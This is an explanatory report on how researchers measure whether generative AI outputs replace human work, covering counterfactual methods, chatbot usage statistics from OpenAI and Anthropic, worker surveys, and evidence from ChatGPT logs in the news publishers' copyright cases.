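# Measuring whether AI outputs replace human-produced work: what usage data show

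## What it means for AI output to replace human work

Generative AI systems are computer programs that produce text, images, code and other material on request. The best known are chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Google also shows AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, above many of its search results. People use these systems to get things that other people used to supply, such as answers to programming questions, translations, illustrations and product descriptions for online shops. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, economists and computer scientists have tried to measure how much of this use replaces human work, how much is new, and how much helps people do their own work. Most study records of behaviour, such as stored chatbot conversations, browsing histories, traffic to publishers' websites, contributions to public sites like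 Wikipedia, freelance contracts and sales. The results matter to publishers, freelancers and the courts that hear copyright claims against AI companies.

A usage record shows that somebody used an AI system. To conclude that this use replaced something, a researcher also needs to know the *counterfactual*, which is what the same person or firm would have done without the system. *Substitution* happens when someone uses an AI output where they would otherwise have used a human-produced work or service. *Complementarity* is the opposite and happens when using AI raises the use of human-produced work or the demand for it, as when a chatbot's answer mentions a book and the user buys it. The same person's AI use can have both effects, even on the same day.

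Economists usually call two goods substitutes if a higher price for one raises demand for the other, and complements if it lowers that demand. In *Valuing New Goods in a Model with Complementarities*, Gentzkow (2006) found that the printed Washington Post and its website were substitutes once he allowed for differences in people's taste for news. Removing the website would have given the printed paper another 27,000 readers a day, or 1.5%. The two had looked like strong complements in the raw data because people who like news more tend to read it in both places. Data on chatbot use can mislead in the same way. Someone who asks Claude about history every evening probably reads more history than her neighbour does, but that doesn't show whether using Claude reduces her reading.

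"Substitute" and "complement" are also used more loosely. *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (2026) applies "substitute" to a writer who asks a model for a whole essay and "complement" to one who uses it for ideas. Similarly, Anthropic's January 2026 *Anthropic Economic Index report* sorted Claude conversations into *automation*, where the user hands over a task with little further input, and *augmentation*, where the user works on a task or learns together with Claude. It classified 45% of conversations from November 2025 as automation and 52% as augmentation. These labels describe how a person and a machine divide the work, not who would have done it otherwise. A shopkeeper who has a model write a text that would otherwise not have been written replaces nobody, while a novelist who discusses every chapter with a chatbot may be replacing an editor.

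### What the user might have done instead

Someone who asks a chatbot how a tax rule applies to her might otherwise have read an existing human work, such as a newspaper's guide to the rule, paid an accountant, worked it out alone, or let the matter drop. The conversation could look identical in all four cases, but a newspaper loses a visit in the first, an accountant loses a fee in the second, and nobody else loses any income in the last two.

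The simplest way to find out whether AI replaces human work is to ask workers. The research group Epoch AI surveyed 1,106 employed US adults for *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026), and 20% said that AI now handles all or nearly all of at least one task that they or their team used to give to a coworker or contractor. Because this is a share of workers, someone who handed over one report counts the same as someone who hands over all their data analysis. The figure therefore does not give the share of AI use that takes work from someone else.

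Other measures assume that people would have done the work without AI. The U.S. Census Bureau, in *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026), asked people how many more hours they would have needed to finish their work without AI, and 31% chose one to two hours. Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) make the same assumption in *Offloading Score*. They record a software developer's keystrokes and screenshots and break the session into *n* steps. Wherever the developer used an AI tool, they simulate the steps an average user would have needed without it, which gives a longer session of *m* steps. The score is the share of steps saved, (*m* − *n*)/*m*, so a job that took six steps with the tool and would have taken ten without it scores 0.4. Human judges rated more than 85% of a sample of the simulated steps as plausible. The score depends on how an average user would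 have done the job, and it doesn't measure whether this developer would have done the work without AI.

People may often use AI for work they would not otherwise have done. For *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (2025), Anthropic surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers, who estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have happened without it. Their examples included data dashboards, small repairs to badly structured code, and exploratory work that would not have been worthwhile by hand. The questionnaire, Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, asked what share of the work "no one would have done" without Claude and offered five bands, each 20 percentage points wide. The 27% is therefore based on rough guesses by early users at the company that makes the product. Even if the true share is half as large, counting every AI use as a replacement will overstate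 substitution. *AI is a common workplace tool* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports both replacement and new work in the general workforce. Among employed Americans whose AI use is mostly for work or evenly split between work and personal life, 27% reported that AI had taken over some of their existing tasks, and 21% that it had led them to start new ones.

### Two denominators

Suppose an online shop generates 1,000 product descriptions with an AI system. Without it, nobody would have written 700 of them, the owner would have written 200 herself, and she would have paid freelancers to write the other 100.

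The *displacement rate* is the share of AI uses that replace a use of human work. For paid work it is 100 out of 1,000, or 10%. For all human work, including the owner's own, it is 300 out of 1,000, or 30%. The company that sells the system could accurately report that 90% of these outputs did not replace a freelancer's work.

Now suppose that freelancers would have had 200 jobs of this kind in all if the AI system had not existed. They have lost 100 of them. The *market loss*, meaning the share of a human market's readers, jobs or sales that disappears because of AI, is 50%. The 10% and the 50% count the same 100 lost jobs and divide them by different totals:

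market loss = displacement rate × (number of AI uses ÷ size of the human market without AI)

With the shop's numbers, that is 0.10 × (1,000 ÷ 200) = 0.5. If freelancers would otherwise have had 2,000 such jobs, the loss would be 5%.

If the shop generates 10,000 descriptions instead of 1,000, and nobody would have written the extra 9,000, the displacement rate for paid work falls from 10% to 1%, but freelancers still lose the same 100 jobs. Cheap output encourages this kind of use, so a low or falling displacement rate is weak evidence that a human market is safe. The measured loss also depends partly on which jobs are counted as the market. If the 100 lost jobs come out of 20,000 freelance writing jobs of every kind, the loss is half a percent, but writers who specialised in product descriptions lose a larger share of their work.

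Studies of music and film piracy measured displacement both per unpaid copy and as a share of all purchases. Rob and Waldfogel (2004), in *Piracy on the High C's*, surveyed 412 students about 8,200 albums and estimated that each downloaded album displaced about 0.2 of a purchase, possibly much more. Downloading reduced purchases in the sample by about 10%. The students valued the albums they downloaded a third to a half less than the ones they bought, which helps explain why many downloads did not replace a purchase. Rob and Waldfogel (2006), in *Piracy on the Silver Screen*, found that a first unpaid viewing of a film displaced about one paid viewing. Yet paid viewing fell by only 3.5%, because unpaid viewing made up 5.2% of the total.

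The net effect also depends on complementarity, the work that AI use adds for people. If the shop in the example hires freelancers to check 30 of its AI-written descriptions, the net loss is 70 jobs, or 35%. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar offset across an economy, in which a technology that replaces some labour also lowers prices, and employment can rise if customers respond by buying much more. Whether they do needs to be measured market by market.

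### Which human works are at stake

An AI output can compete with an existing human work, such as a published article or a stock photograph. The work remains, but its publisher loses a visit, a subscription or a licence fee. AI can also replace work that would have been made to order. If a shop uses AI instead of a freelancer, the freelancer's version is never made, and researchers can count only the missing job.

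AI also affects works that nobody has made yet, such as an answer that a programmer would have posted on a public forum next month or an article that a newspaper would have commissioned next year. It affects them indirectly, by changing what their makers earn and whether they have an audience, which takes longer to appear and is harder to trace. One request can affect several kinds of work. A programmer who asks a chatbot about an error message may skip a visit to an old forum answer, and may also not post a question whose answer thousands of others would have read. Counting visits to the old answer measures the first loss but misses the second, which is larger.

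### Estimating what would have happened

Comparing people who saw an AI output with people who did not is rarely enough to show that the output replaced human work. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) reports that users clicked on a search result in 8% of visits to pages with an AI Overview and in 15% of visits to pages without one. The researchers do not attribute this difference to AI Overviews because they only observed the searches. Google may show AI Overviews mainly for questions that people tend to settle without clicking anyway.

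A common remedy is *difference-in-differences*. The researcher takes a group that AI affects and a less affected one, measures how each changed over the same period, and subtracts one change from the other. Here is an invented case, with monthly jobs on a freelance website:

| | Before chatbots | After chatbots | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing jobs | 1,000 | 700 | −300 |
| Event photography jobs | 800 | 700 | −100 |
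| Difference between the changes | | | −200 |

Writing fell from 1,000 jobs to 700. Photography, which chatbots can't do, lost 100 jobs in the same months, perhaps because the economy was weak. The method assumes writing would also have lost 100 jobs without chatbots, which gives a counterfactual of 900 jobs. It attributes the other 200 lost jobs to chatbots, a market loss of 22% (200 of 900).

The estimate assumes that, without chatbots, both groups would have moved in parallel. Nobody can check this directly. Researchers can check whether the groups moved together beforehand, which supports the assumption but doesn't prove it, since many things besides AI can make the groups diverge later. They also have to decide whether "parallel" means shrinking by the same percentage or by the same number of jobs. If it means the same percentage, writing would have fallen to 875 jobs without chatbots,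 and the loss due to chatbots would be 175.

Much of the skill in measuring replacement lies in choosing the comparison group. In *The Impact of LLM Adoption on Online User Behavior*, Padilla, Lam and colleagues (2025) tracked the desktop browsing of 2,041 Americans who all at some point started using a chatbot, which runs on a large language model (LLM). They compared people who had already started with people who had not started yet, and left out those who never did, reasoning that eventual adopters resemble one another more. They still had to assume that, without chatbots, early and late adopters' browsing would have changed in the same way.

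A randomised experiment avoids that assumption by letting chance decide who gets the AI system. If the groups are large, they will be alike on average in every respect, including taste, income and things nobody measured, so a later difference between them is the effect of the system. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) analyses an experiment of this kind that The Washington Post ran in October and November 2024. The newspaper used browser cookies to assign 37,561 readers who searched its site to two groups. Of these, 26,639 saw ordinary search results, and 10,922 saw an AI answer above the results. The proportion of readers who got the AI answer varied from day to day, and the groups differed slightly before their first search, though adjusting for this barely changed the estimates. Such experiments are scarce because usually only the owner of a service can run one. Their results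 also hold only for that service's users during the weeks of the experiment.

### What the records contain

Freelance platforms and shops record payments, which come closest to measuring the loss that worries workers. But these records don't show why payments fell, and they omit jobs that nobody posted. Public websites record contributions such as questions, answers and edits to encyclopedia articles. Browsing panels and publishers' own servers record visits. Padilla and colleagues' panel covered desktop browsing, so it would miss a question someone asked a chatbot on a phone.

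Conversation logs, the stored text of exchanges with a chatbot, contain the user's requests and the chatbot's replies. They usually omit the user's occupation, as Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, and they contain nothing about people who do not use the chatbot. They also don't show what would have happened without the chatbot. Anthropic has tried to approximate this by having Claude read conversations and judge whether the user could have done the task alone. Claude estimated that users could have done so 96% of the time for everyday personal matters and 82% of the time for software development. But being able to do a task doesn't mean the user would have done it. Most people could write their own product descriptions, yet 700 of the shop's 1,000 would not have been written without AI.

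## What people ask chatbots for and what they receive

The companies that run chatbots hold the largest collections of conversation logs, and two of them, OpenAI and Anthropic, regularly publish statistics from theirs. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by OpenAI employees, analyses conversations from ChatGPT's consumer plans. Anthropic publishes a series of reports on Claude called the Economic Index. Both companies can count what people ask for and what they receive. These counts show which kinds of human work AI output could be replacing, but not what users would have done without a chatbot.

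### How a company sorts conversations that nobody reads

OpenAI and Anthropic both state that their researchers do not read the conversations behind these statistics. A language model does the reading.

*What ChatGPT Users Want*, a summary of OpenAI's ChatGPT study by the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports a sample of 1.58 million messages from 1.1 million conversations that adults held between May 2024 and July 2025. *How people are using ChatGPT*, OpenAI's announcement of the study, gives 1.5 million conversations. The results are shares of messages, so someone who sends fifty messages a day counts fifty times as much as someone who sends one.

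OpenAI then removes identifying information from the text, as described in its guide to OpenAI Signals (OpenAI, 2026). Signals continues the study with regular statistics. It excludes users who give their age as under 18 and users who have opted out of having their data used for training. The second exclusion may affect measurements of paid work, since people who handle confidential documents have more reason than most to opt out.

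Next, a language model (GPT-5 in the ChatGPT study) applies a written rubric to each message. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) applies the same categories to a public set of conversations and prints the rubric's wording in an appendix. One prompt has the model judge whether the user's last message is likely to be part of work, with "rewrite this HR complaint" as an example of work and "does ice reduce pimples?" as an example of non-work. Another prompt sorts messages by intent. *Asking* means seeking information or advice, *doing* means requesting that ChatGPT perform a task, and *expressing* covers messages that do neither.

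The researchers classified single messages rather than whole conversations because, as Deming explained on his blog, forklightning, many people keep one endless chat that jumps between subjects. They also gave the model the ten messages before each one, since a request like "make this friendlier" is unclear on its own. If the user had just pasted in a letter to her landlord, the model could label the request as "doing", as not work, and as an edit of her own text. The researchers gave the model no information about the user's job or education, so if she were a letting agent writing for a client, it would have to infer that from the chat.

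Anthropic's tool, Anthropic Insights, also begins with questions that researchers write in advance. According to the company's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), Claude answers each question for every conversation in the sample. Software tallies the multiple-choice answers and groups the open-ended ones by similarity, and Claude writes a short description of each group. The tool drops any group with too few conversations or accounts, so that nobody can pick out an individual. OpenAI also withholds figures for small groups and adds a little random noise to the rest.

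The last step is to check the model's labels against human ones. The ChatGPT researchers could not have people label private messages, so they used WildChat, a public collection of conversations from a free chatbot that academics set up for research. According to Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, a blogger's critique of the method, the check covered only 149 conversations, and the human labellers often disagreed with one another. A topic that makes up 2% of messages would appear about three times in that sample, too few to tell whether the model recognises it. The labellers' disagreement also makes their labels a weak test of the model. Deming himself calls the classification of messages "an art rather than a science".

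WildChat users are also unusual. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a later paper with the same title as the OpenAI study, analyses conversations donated by people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, and finds that WildChat overstates programming by a factor of four to seven. A model that labels WildChat well has therefore been tested more on code than on recipes or family letters, and nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the test on ordinary ChatGPT messages. The donated conversations partly solve this problem because the researchers have the text. They sorted it twice, once into OpenAI's published topics and once by letting software find clusters without a preset list, which produced between 36 and 53 topics per country.

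### What people ask ChatGPT for

Most consumer use of ChatGPT is unrelated to paid work. Chatterji and colleagues found that non-work messages rose from 53% of the total in mid-2024 to more than 70% a year later. Deming puts the later figure at 73%. Work messages grew 3.4-fold over that year, while other messages grew eightfold.

Practical guidance makes up 28.3% of messages, writing 28.1% and seeking information 21.3%. Practical guidance includes how-to advice, health and fitness, and tutoring. Tutoring alone accounts for 10.2% of all messages, or more than 260 million a day. Computer programming accounts for 4.2% of messages, and relationships and personal reflection for 1.9%.

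The tutoring figure shows that a topic's share of messages reveals little about replacement. At a displacement rate of 1%, meaning one tutoring message in a hundred replaced a question to a paid tutor, tutors would lose 2.6 million questions a day. Chatbot logs cannot show whether that would be a large share of the market, because they do not record how many questions tutors used to answer.

Trends in these shares can mislead too, and the falling share for writing gives freelance writers little reassurance. Writing fell from 34% to 24% of messages within a year, but Deming's growth rates imply that total messages rose almost sixfold over about the same period. The number of writing messages therefore roughly quadrupled.

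OpenAI sorted messages by intent and classed 49% as asking, 40% as doing and 11% as expressing. Asking and doing were level in mid-2024, but by July 2025 asking had reached 52%. The two may replace different kinds of human work. Someone who asks for facts may skip a web page that a person wrote. Deming calls the information topic, about 90% of which is asking, the closest substitute for web search. Someone who has ChatGPT do a task gets a finished text, picture or piece of code that may replace one a person would have made. Asking is still the largest category outside work, but OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that people are more than twice as likely to use ChatGPT for doing at work as elsewhere. Despite the title, that figure compares use at work with use elsewhere, not one year with another.

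The same August 2026 publication puts multimedia at 7.8% of messages worldwide, and at more than one in ten in Brazil and Colombia. These figures don't measure how much work illustrators lost, because the category includes analysing and finding images as well as making them, and a large share of the generated pictures may be ones that nobody would have paid for.

The ChatGPT researchers also linked some messages to the user's occupation, under rules that suppressed results for small groups, and matched the messages to standard lists of work activities. "Making decisions and solving problems" ranked first or second in every occupation for which they could report at least two activities, including sales, where Deming had expected selling to rank first. If ChatGPT replaces anyone in these uses, it may often be a colleague the user would have asked for advice. Colleagues rarely charge for such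 advice, so payment records will not show the change.

### How much text ChatGPT writes from scratch at work

Writing is the most common use of ChatGPT at work, at about 40% of work-related messages in June 2025. About two thirds of writing messages ask ChatGPT to edit, critique, translate or otherwise modify the user's text. Edits and critiques make up 10.6% of all messages and translations 4.5%. Together they account for more than half of writing messages.

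These figures give a rough ceiling on how often people at work ask ChatGPT for new text. If two thirds of writing requests modify existing text, one third may ask for something new:

0.40 × ⅓ ≈ 0.13

About 13% of work messages ask for writing from scratch. Since work messages are about 27% of all consumer messages, these requests make up between 3% and 4% of the total.

The calculation assumes that the one-third share, which comes from all writing messages, also holds for writing at work, where it may differ. Harvard's D3, a research institute, applied the two-thirds figure to writing at work, but the summary of the paper that National Review quotes applies it to all writing messages. If half of work writing were new text, the result would be 20%, and if a quarter were, it would be 10%. The result is a ceiling in the sense that it counts everything that is not a modification as a new text,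 including a second or third attempt at the same one.

The 13% figure describes what users request, not what they would have done without ChatGPT, so it doesn't measure displacement. An office worker who asks for a first draft of an invitation would probably have written it herself in five minutes. The figure also doesn't set an upper limit on displacement, because the two thirds of writing requests it excludes contain work that people do for a living. Translation counts as modifying the user's text, yet a company that has ChatGPT translate its product manual may be doing without a translator it used to pay. Editing and critique are paid work as well. The figure does show that most work use doesn't consist of requests for finished texts.

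### Delegation and collaboration on Claude

Automation in Anthropic's Economic Index includes conversations in which the user only asks for changes to the result, such as making an email sound more casual. Augmentation includes conversations in which the user gets feedback on their own work.

The split between automation and augmentation depends heavily on how people reach Claude. In September 2025, Anthropic (2025) reported that automation made up about half of conversations on Claude.ai, its chat service, and 77% of traffic through its programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send requests to Claude. Anthropic found that by November 2025 automation had fallen to 45% on Claude.ai, below the share of augmentation, but still dominated API traffic.

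The gap between the two is partly a matter of definition. When an online shop's software sends Claude 1,000 requests for product descriptions overnight, nobody is there to discuss the wording, so all 1,000 count as automation, including 700 that nobody would otherwise have written and 100 that a freelancer would have written.

Anthropic's labels also don't match OpenAI's. Anthropic gives translating a document as an example of automation, while OpenAI classifies it as modifying the user's text. The same request could therefore be cited as evidence that AI takes over whole tasks or that it only polishes what people write. According to Deming, the two companies' results also differ because Anthropic classified only messages it could match to job tasks, while the ChatGPT study included all messages, and "doing" requests are more common at work.

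### What Claude's users take away

In its June 2026 report, Anthropic added a classifier that records the main thing Claude produced in each conversation, using more than 30 categories. Sorting by output is more relevant to replacement than sorting by topic, because human work also has outputs, such as an editor's edited text or a consultant's report.

The classifier found an output in 93% of conversations in the chat service and in Cowork, a version of Claude that carries out longer tasks. The most common outputs were explanations (17%), documents and reports (15%) and guidance (11%). Conversational outputs such as explanations and written products such as documents each made up about a third of conversations, and code and technical work made up about a sixth. The classifier counts an explanation of why bread rises as an output, just as it counts a business plan, so 93% is not the share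 of conversations that end in something a person might have sold.

What people take away depends on the purpose of the conversation, which Anthropic classifies as work, coursework or personal.

| Purpose | Commonest outputs, as a share of conversations with that purpose |
|---|---|
| Work | Documents and reports 20%, explanations 9%, email drafts 7%, analyses and summaries 6% |
| Coursework | Documents and reports 21%, explanations 20%, educational materials 11%, academic papers 6% |
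| Personal | Explanations 25%, recommendations 22%, documents 6% |

Work accounts for 80% of conversations that produce marketing content, 81% of those that produce blog posts or articles and 82% of those that produce database queries. More than 80% of conversations that produce creative writing are personal, and most of those produce fan fiction, invented worlds or poetry. The 13% that are for work produce mainly short video scripts, screenplays and speeches. Translation divides almost evenly, with 42% for work and 44% personal.

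Chatbot-written fan fiction probably displaces very little paid work, because people rarely hire writers to produce it. If it replaces anything human, it is more likely to be time spent reading other people's stories. Marketing copy and blog posts could displace more paid work, since businesses have long paid freelancers and agencies for both. But usage logs don't show whether a firm has stopped hiring a copywriter or never had a blog until Claude made it cheap.

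When people use Claude in chat or Cowork to produce a blog post or article, the median conversation takes 13 rounds of exchange. In Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, the median session that produces one contains a single human prompt, although Anthropic found that the underlying requests were similar.

Anthropic had Claude rate, from 1 to 5, how much it decided on its own in each conversation, and the rating was higher in Claude Code for 26 of 31 kinds of output. About two thirds of the average gap of 0.37 points came from people delegating more of the same tasks, and the rest came from a different mix of outputs. Claude Code sessions use Anthropic's most capable models much more often, but a gap of 0.26 points remained when both products ran on the same model family, so the degree of delegation depends partly on the product.

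### From automation to substitution

Both companies sometimes treat augmentation as a sign that AI is not replacing people. OpenAI's guide to Signals says that policymakers could focus on productivity and job quality if usage patterns "suggest augmentation rather than replacement". Anthropic's June report found that conversations about the tasks of better-paid occupations had 1.53 times as many turns as those about the worst-paid third, and that Claude wrote 1.34 times as much per turn. Anthropic argued that this pattern looks "more labor-augmenting than labor-displacing" because people stay involved in the most valuable work.

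But that describes the person typing, who may still be using the chatbot in place of someone else. A novelist, for example, might discuss every chapter with a chatbot instead of an editor.

Labeling AI use as automated or collaborative can be a misleading guide to whether it replaces human work. Suppose 100 blog posts are made in each way. A web developer uses Claude Code to fill a new site with 100 posts, 95 of which nobody would have commissioned. Small business owners make the other 100 through chat, with 13 rounds per post, and 40 of these replace posts that a freelancer used to write. The displacement rate is 5% for the automated posts and 40% for the collaborative ones. Someone who counted all the automated posts and none of the collaborative ones as substitution would report 100 replaced posts, when the true number is 45, and 95 of the posts they counted would have replaced nothing.

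The label still carries some information. People who used to hand a whole job to a contractor will often want to hand a whole job to Claude, so replacing contractors with AI would probably produce a shift towards delegation. But more reliable models would probably produce the same shift, as would more customers moving from the chat window to Claude Code. To tell these explanations apart, researchers have to ask the users.

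### What users would otherwise have bought

In April 2026, Anthropic began inviting a random sample of Claude users to take a survey. It linked their answers to their use of Claude between mid-May and early June, drawing up to 20 sessions per person. It excluded people with fewer than five sessions, which left about 9,700 respondents. Of these, 86% said AI had made their work faster, 82% said it had widened the scope of their work, and 69% said it had made their work better. 27% said it had saved them money on services they would otherwise have bought.

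That last answer is the closest either company's data comes to showing what users would have done without a chatbot. A respondent who reports saving money on a designer is saying that she would otherwise have paid one. Lost sales like this matter most to people who sell their services.

Like the 20% in Epoch AI's survey of workers, though, the 27% is a share of people, not of uses, so someone who saved one translator's fee counts as much as a manager who cancelled every translation contract. The answers don't include sums of money, so they can't show how much any market lost. "Services" might also include software subscriptions, and cancelling those removes no human work, or at least none that the user was buying directly. People also sometimes misjudge what they would have paid for, and may count as a saving a lawyer's letter they would never have ordered.

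The respondents also differ from the general public. Computer and mathematical occupations make up about 30% of them but only 4% of US employment, and managers make up 23% compared with 7%. Only 12% are women, which affects the results because the automated share of women's sessions was 7.3 percentage points lower than that of men in similar occupations. Regular users who answer a survey from Anthropic have probably found more uses for Claude than most people have, so 27% is more likely too high than too low as an estimate for all workers.

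Linking the survey to the logs could also directly test whether automation implies substitution. If delegation meant replacement, people with more automated sessions should report more savings on outside services. In its main text, Anthropic breaks down several other answers this way. Heavier delegators were more optimistic about their pay and their chances of finding a new job, and more of them felt that AI was raising the value of their skills, but these answers don't settle whether they were replacing others. Respondents in general worried less about their own jobs than about other people's, and over a third saw a greater than 60% chance that a junior colleague would lose their job within a year. These are forecasts by people who watch AI closely, and they provide little evidence about jobs that AI has already replaced. They do suggest that Claude users expect the losses to fall on people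 other than themselves.

### What the logs leave out

Each company has data only on its own users, and those users differ. Around 70% of ChatGPT messages are unrelated to work, whereas personal conversations make up about 35% of Claude chat and Cowork use on weekdays and just under half at weekends. Part of the gap arises because Anthropic counts coursework separately. People also move between services. Technical help fell from nearly 12% to 5% of ChatGPT messages in a year, and a reader suggested to Deming that programmers might have switched to Microsoft's Copilot or Claude, which is hard to rule out from ChatGPT's logs. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) covers only individual accounts, through September 2026, and excludes Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI warns that it probably understates business and technical use, where paying customers are most likely to have had a human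 alternative.

Both companies use their own models to grade their own conversations. Bias in the company's favor is a smaller risk than the model's tendency to answer every question. Anthropic warns outside researchers that Claude will judge every conversation if the question requires it. Asked to infer users' attitudes to running, Claude might decide that someone who wanted book recommendations dislikes running because they seem to prefer sitting down. A question such as "what would this user have done without AI?" would invite similar guesswork. Poor wording can also distort results. When a research group at Oxford studied Claude conversations in 2026, Anthropic discarded the results of one question because it suspected that a badly phrased prompt had produced misleading descriptions.

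Outsiders have little chance to catch such errors. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that analyses by AI companies often answer the companies' own questions. In response, Anthropic let groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, each choose their own questions for an analysis of about 250,000 conversations. The groups received tallies and descriptions but not the conversations themselves. Experts in the news copyright cases, covered in the next section, have had a closer look at some chatbot logs.

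The categories and samples also keep changing, which makes trends hard to follow. OpenAI sorted messages into 24 topics in the 2025 study, but *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) used a classifier with 53 categories to measure how many kinds of task each person tries. By that measure, people had doubled the range of tasks they had tried within six months of signing up. Presumably, people used to turn to another person or website for some of the added tasks, while others were new, but the count doesn't distinguish between the two.

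Until June 2026, each Economic Index report used a sample from a single week; Anthropic now samples every day. According to the June report, conversations about tax were eight times as common on 14 April 2026, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. A sample from that week would make Claude look like a much more serious rival to accountants than a sample from a week in May would. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time* reports that the ten most common tasks fell from 24% of Claude.ai traffic in November 2025 to 19% in February 2026. That may well reflect a real spread into new kinds of work, but both figures come from single weeks.

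The June 2026 report was still the latest Economic Index in mid-November, although Anthropic has since published a separate study of about 207,000 research sessions. More reports of the same kind will better describe what people ask for, but they won't show what happens after the chat ends. A user who receives a blog post may publish it, pay an editor to fix it, or write her own instead. Someone who gets an explanation of a court ruling may be satisfied, or may go on to read the newspaper article that reported the ruling.

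## Chatbot answers set against published articles in the news copyright cases

Newspaper publishers want to know whether people who ask ChatGPT about a court ruling still read the article that reported it. Several publishers are suing OpenAI and its partner Microsoft in New York for copying their articles to build chatbots, and the lawsuits have produced evidence that outside researchers rarely get. A court ordered OpenAI to give the publishers' lawyers 20 million ChatGPT conversations, and a filing unsealed in September 2026 quotes executives on how their products affect news sites.

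The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. In April 2025 a dozen similar suits, some of them by book authors, were combined before Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan. The other news publishers suing include the owners of the New York Daily News and the Chicago Tribune, The Intercept, the Center for Investigative Reporting, and Ziff Davis, which runs technology and health sites. OpenAI and Microsoft rely on *fair use*, a rule in US law that allows some copying without the copyright owner's permission. The fourth of the four factors a judge weighs is the effect of the copying on the market for the original work, so evidence of substitution bears directly on who wins.

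### How the publishers got the conversations

The publishers first asked for logs in May 2024, hoping to find conversations in which ChatGPT had reproduced their articles. OpenAI (2025) said in a court filing that it compresses old conversations and has to decompress them before it can search the text, so finding every chat that mentions The New York Times would mean decompressing billions. The two sides agreed to use a sample instead.

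In May 2025 the publishers proposed a sample of 1.4 billion conversations. OpenAI offered 20 million in June, and the publishers asked the court for 120 million before accepting OpenAI's number. In August the publishers chose the conversations from an OpenAI list that gave details such as dates but no text. OpenAI then began removing names, contact details and other identifying information.

The main dispute began in October, when the publishers demanded the whole sample. OpenAI argued that removing names doesn't make conversations harmless if users have described their finances or immigration status. It offered to search the sample for the publishers' text and hand over only the matches. According to OpenAI, the publishers and their expert had estimated that between 0.001% and 0.006% of conversations related to the publishers' works, or 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million. For the rest, OpenAI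 suggested relying on classifier labels similar to those in its published usage statistics.

Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ruled for the publishers in November and again in December. She reasoned that conversations that reproduce an article are relevant to the publishers' claims, and that the others may be relevant to OpenAI's fair use defence because they show what else people do with ChatGPT. Tobitt (2025) reports in *OpenAI ordered to share 20 million ChatGPT user logs with news publishers* that the logs are for "attorneys' eyes only", so the publishers' own staff cannot see them. Law360 reported a further ruling against OpenAI on 5 January 2026, and OpenAI complied. In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million conversations, from before it installed a filter to block copied passages (Bloomberg Law, *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit*, 2026).

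### Counting copies

In September 2026 both sides asked Judge Stein for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. OpenAI set out its reading of the logs in OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). It claims that its expert searched the 20 million conversations for the publishers' articles and found 24 instances of verbatim "regurgitation", meaning that the model repeated text from its training data word for word. That gives a rate of

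24 ÷ 20,000,000 = 1.2 per million conversations.

If copies are rare and occur independently, a count of 24 is compatible with a true average of about 15 to 36 per 20 million conversations. The 95% interval for the rate is therefore roughly 0.8 to 1.8 per million. This range accounts only for chance variation between samples. It assumes that the sample resembles ChatGPT use as a whole and that the expert's search caught every copy.

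OpenAI says the publishers' own experts found similarly low rates. Converted to the same scale, the figures it attributes to them are:

| Whose articles | Verbatim copies per million conversations, according to OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The Times and the Daily News group | 1.1 |
| Ziff Davis | 0.2 |
| Center for Investigative Reporting | 0.08 |
| The Intercept | 0.02 |

These rates can't all come from the same 20 million conversations. One copy in a sample that size is a rate of 0.05 per million, so The Intercept's expert must have used a larger set, perhaps one that included the extra 88 million. The marketing news site PPC Land reports that the experts' opening reports alleged 68 copies in 108 million conversations, or about 0.6 per million. If that total combines the two batches, the older conversations did not raise the rate, even though OpenAI had no filter at the time.

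The publishers dispute whether the logs are complete. In July 2026 they accused OpenAI of deleting conversations and of hiding for two years that it had tools to search for their content, and asked the court to punish it (Law360, *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*). OpenAI replied that the publishers had misrepresented routine practices (Mealey's, *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion*, 2026). PPC Land reports that the publishers are waiting to seek judgment on ChatGPT's outputs until the court settles this dispute, and for now seek judgment on outputs only against Microsoft. If the missing conversations contained unusually many copies, the true rate could lie well outside the interval.

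OpenAI also reports that its expert wrote prompts about 710 randomly chosen articles and found no copying in more than 68,000 outputs. But even if all the outputs were independent, finding no copying would be consistent with a rate of up to about 44 per million, far above the rate in the logs. The publishers' experts tried to extract the publishers' articles using more than 250 million prompts and versions of the models unavailable to ordinary users. According to OpenAI, they recovered parts of fewer than 2.6% of the articles, and on average less than 4.4% of the text of each.

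All of this supports OpenAI's claim that ordinary users rarely receive copied articles. Tobitt reports that the sample was less than 0.05% of the conversations OpenAI had stored, which puts the total above 40 billion. At 1.2 copies per million conversations, 40 billion conversations would contain about 48,000 copies. Many of those copies are probably short, since the longest passages that OpenAI reports from the experts' searches were 29 and 43 words long. Copying on this scale seems unlikely to draw many readers away from a national newspaper.

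### Why a copying rate is not a substitution rate

A chatbot can replace a visit to a news site without copying a sentence from it. OpenAI gives Gustavo Dudamel's appointment as music director of the New York Philharmonic as one example of a fact that nobody owns. If someone learns of the appointment from a paraphrased ChatGPT answer, she may have no further reason to open the article that announced it, and a search for copied text will find nothing.

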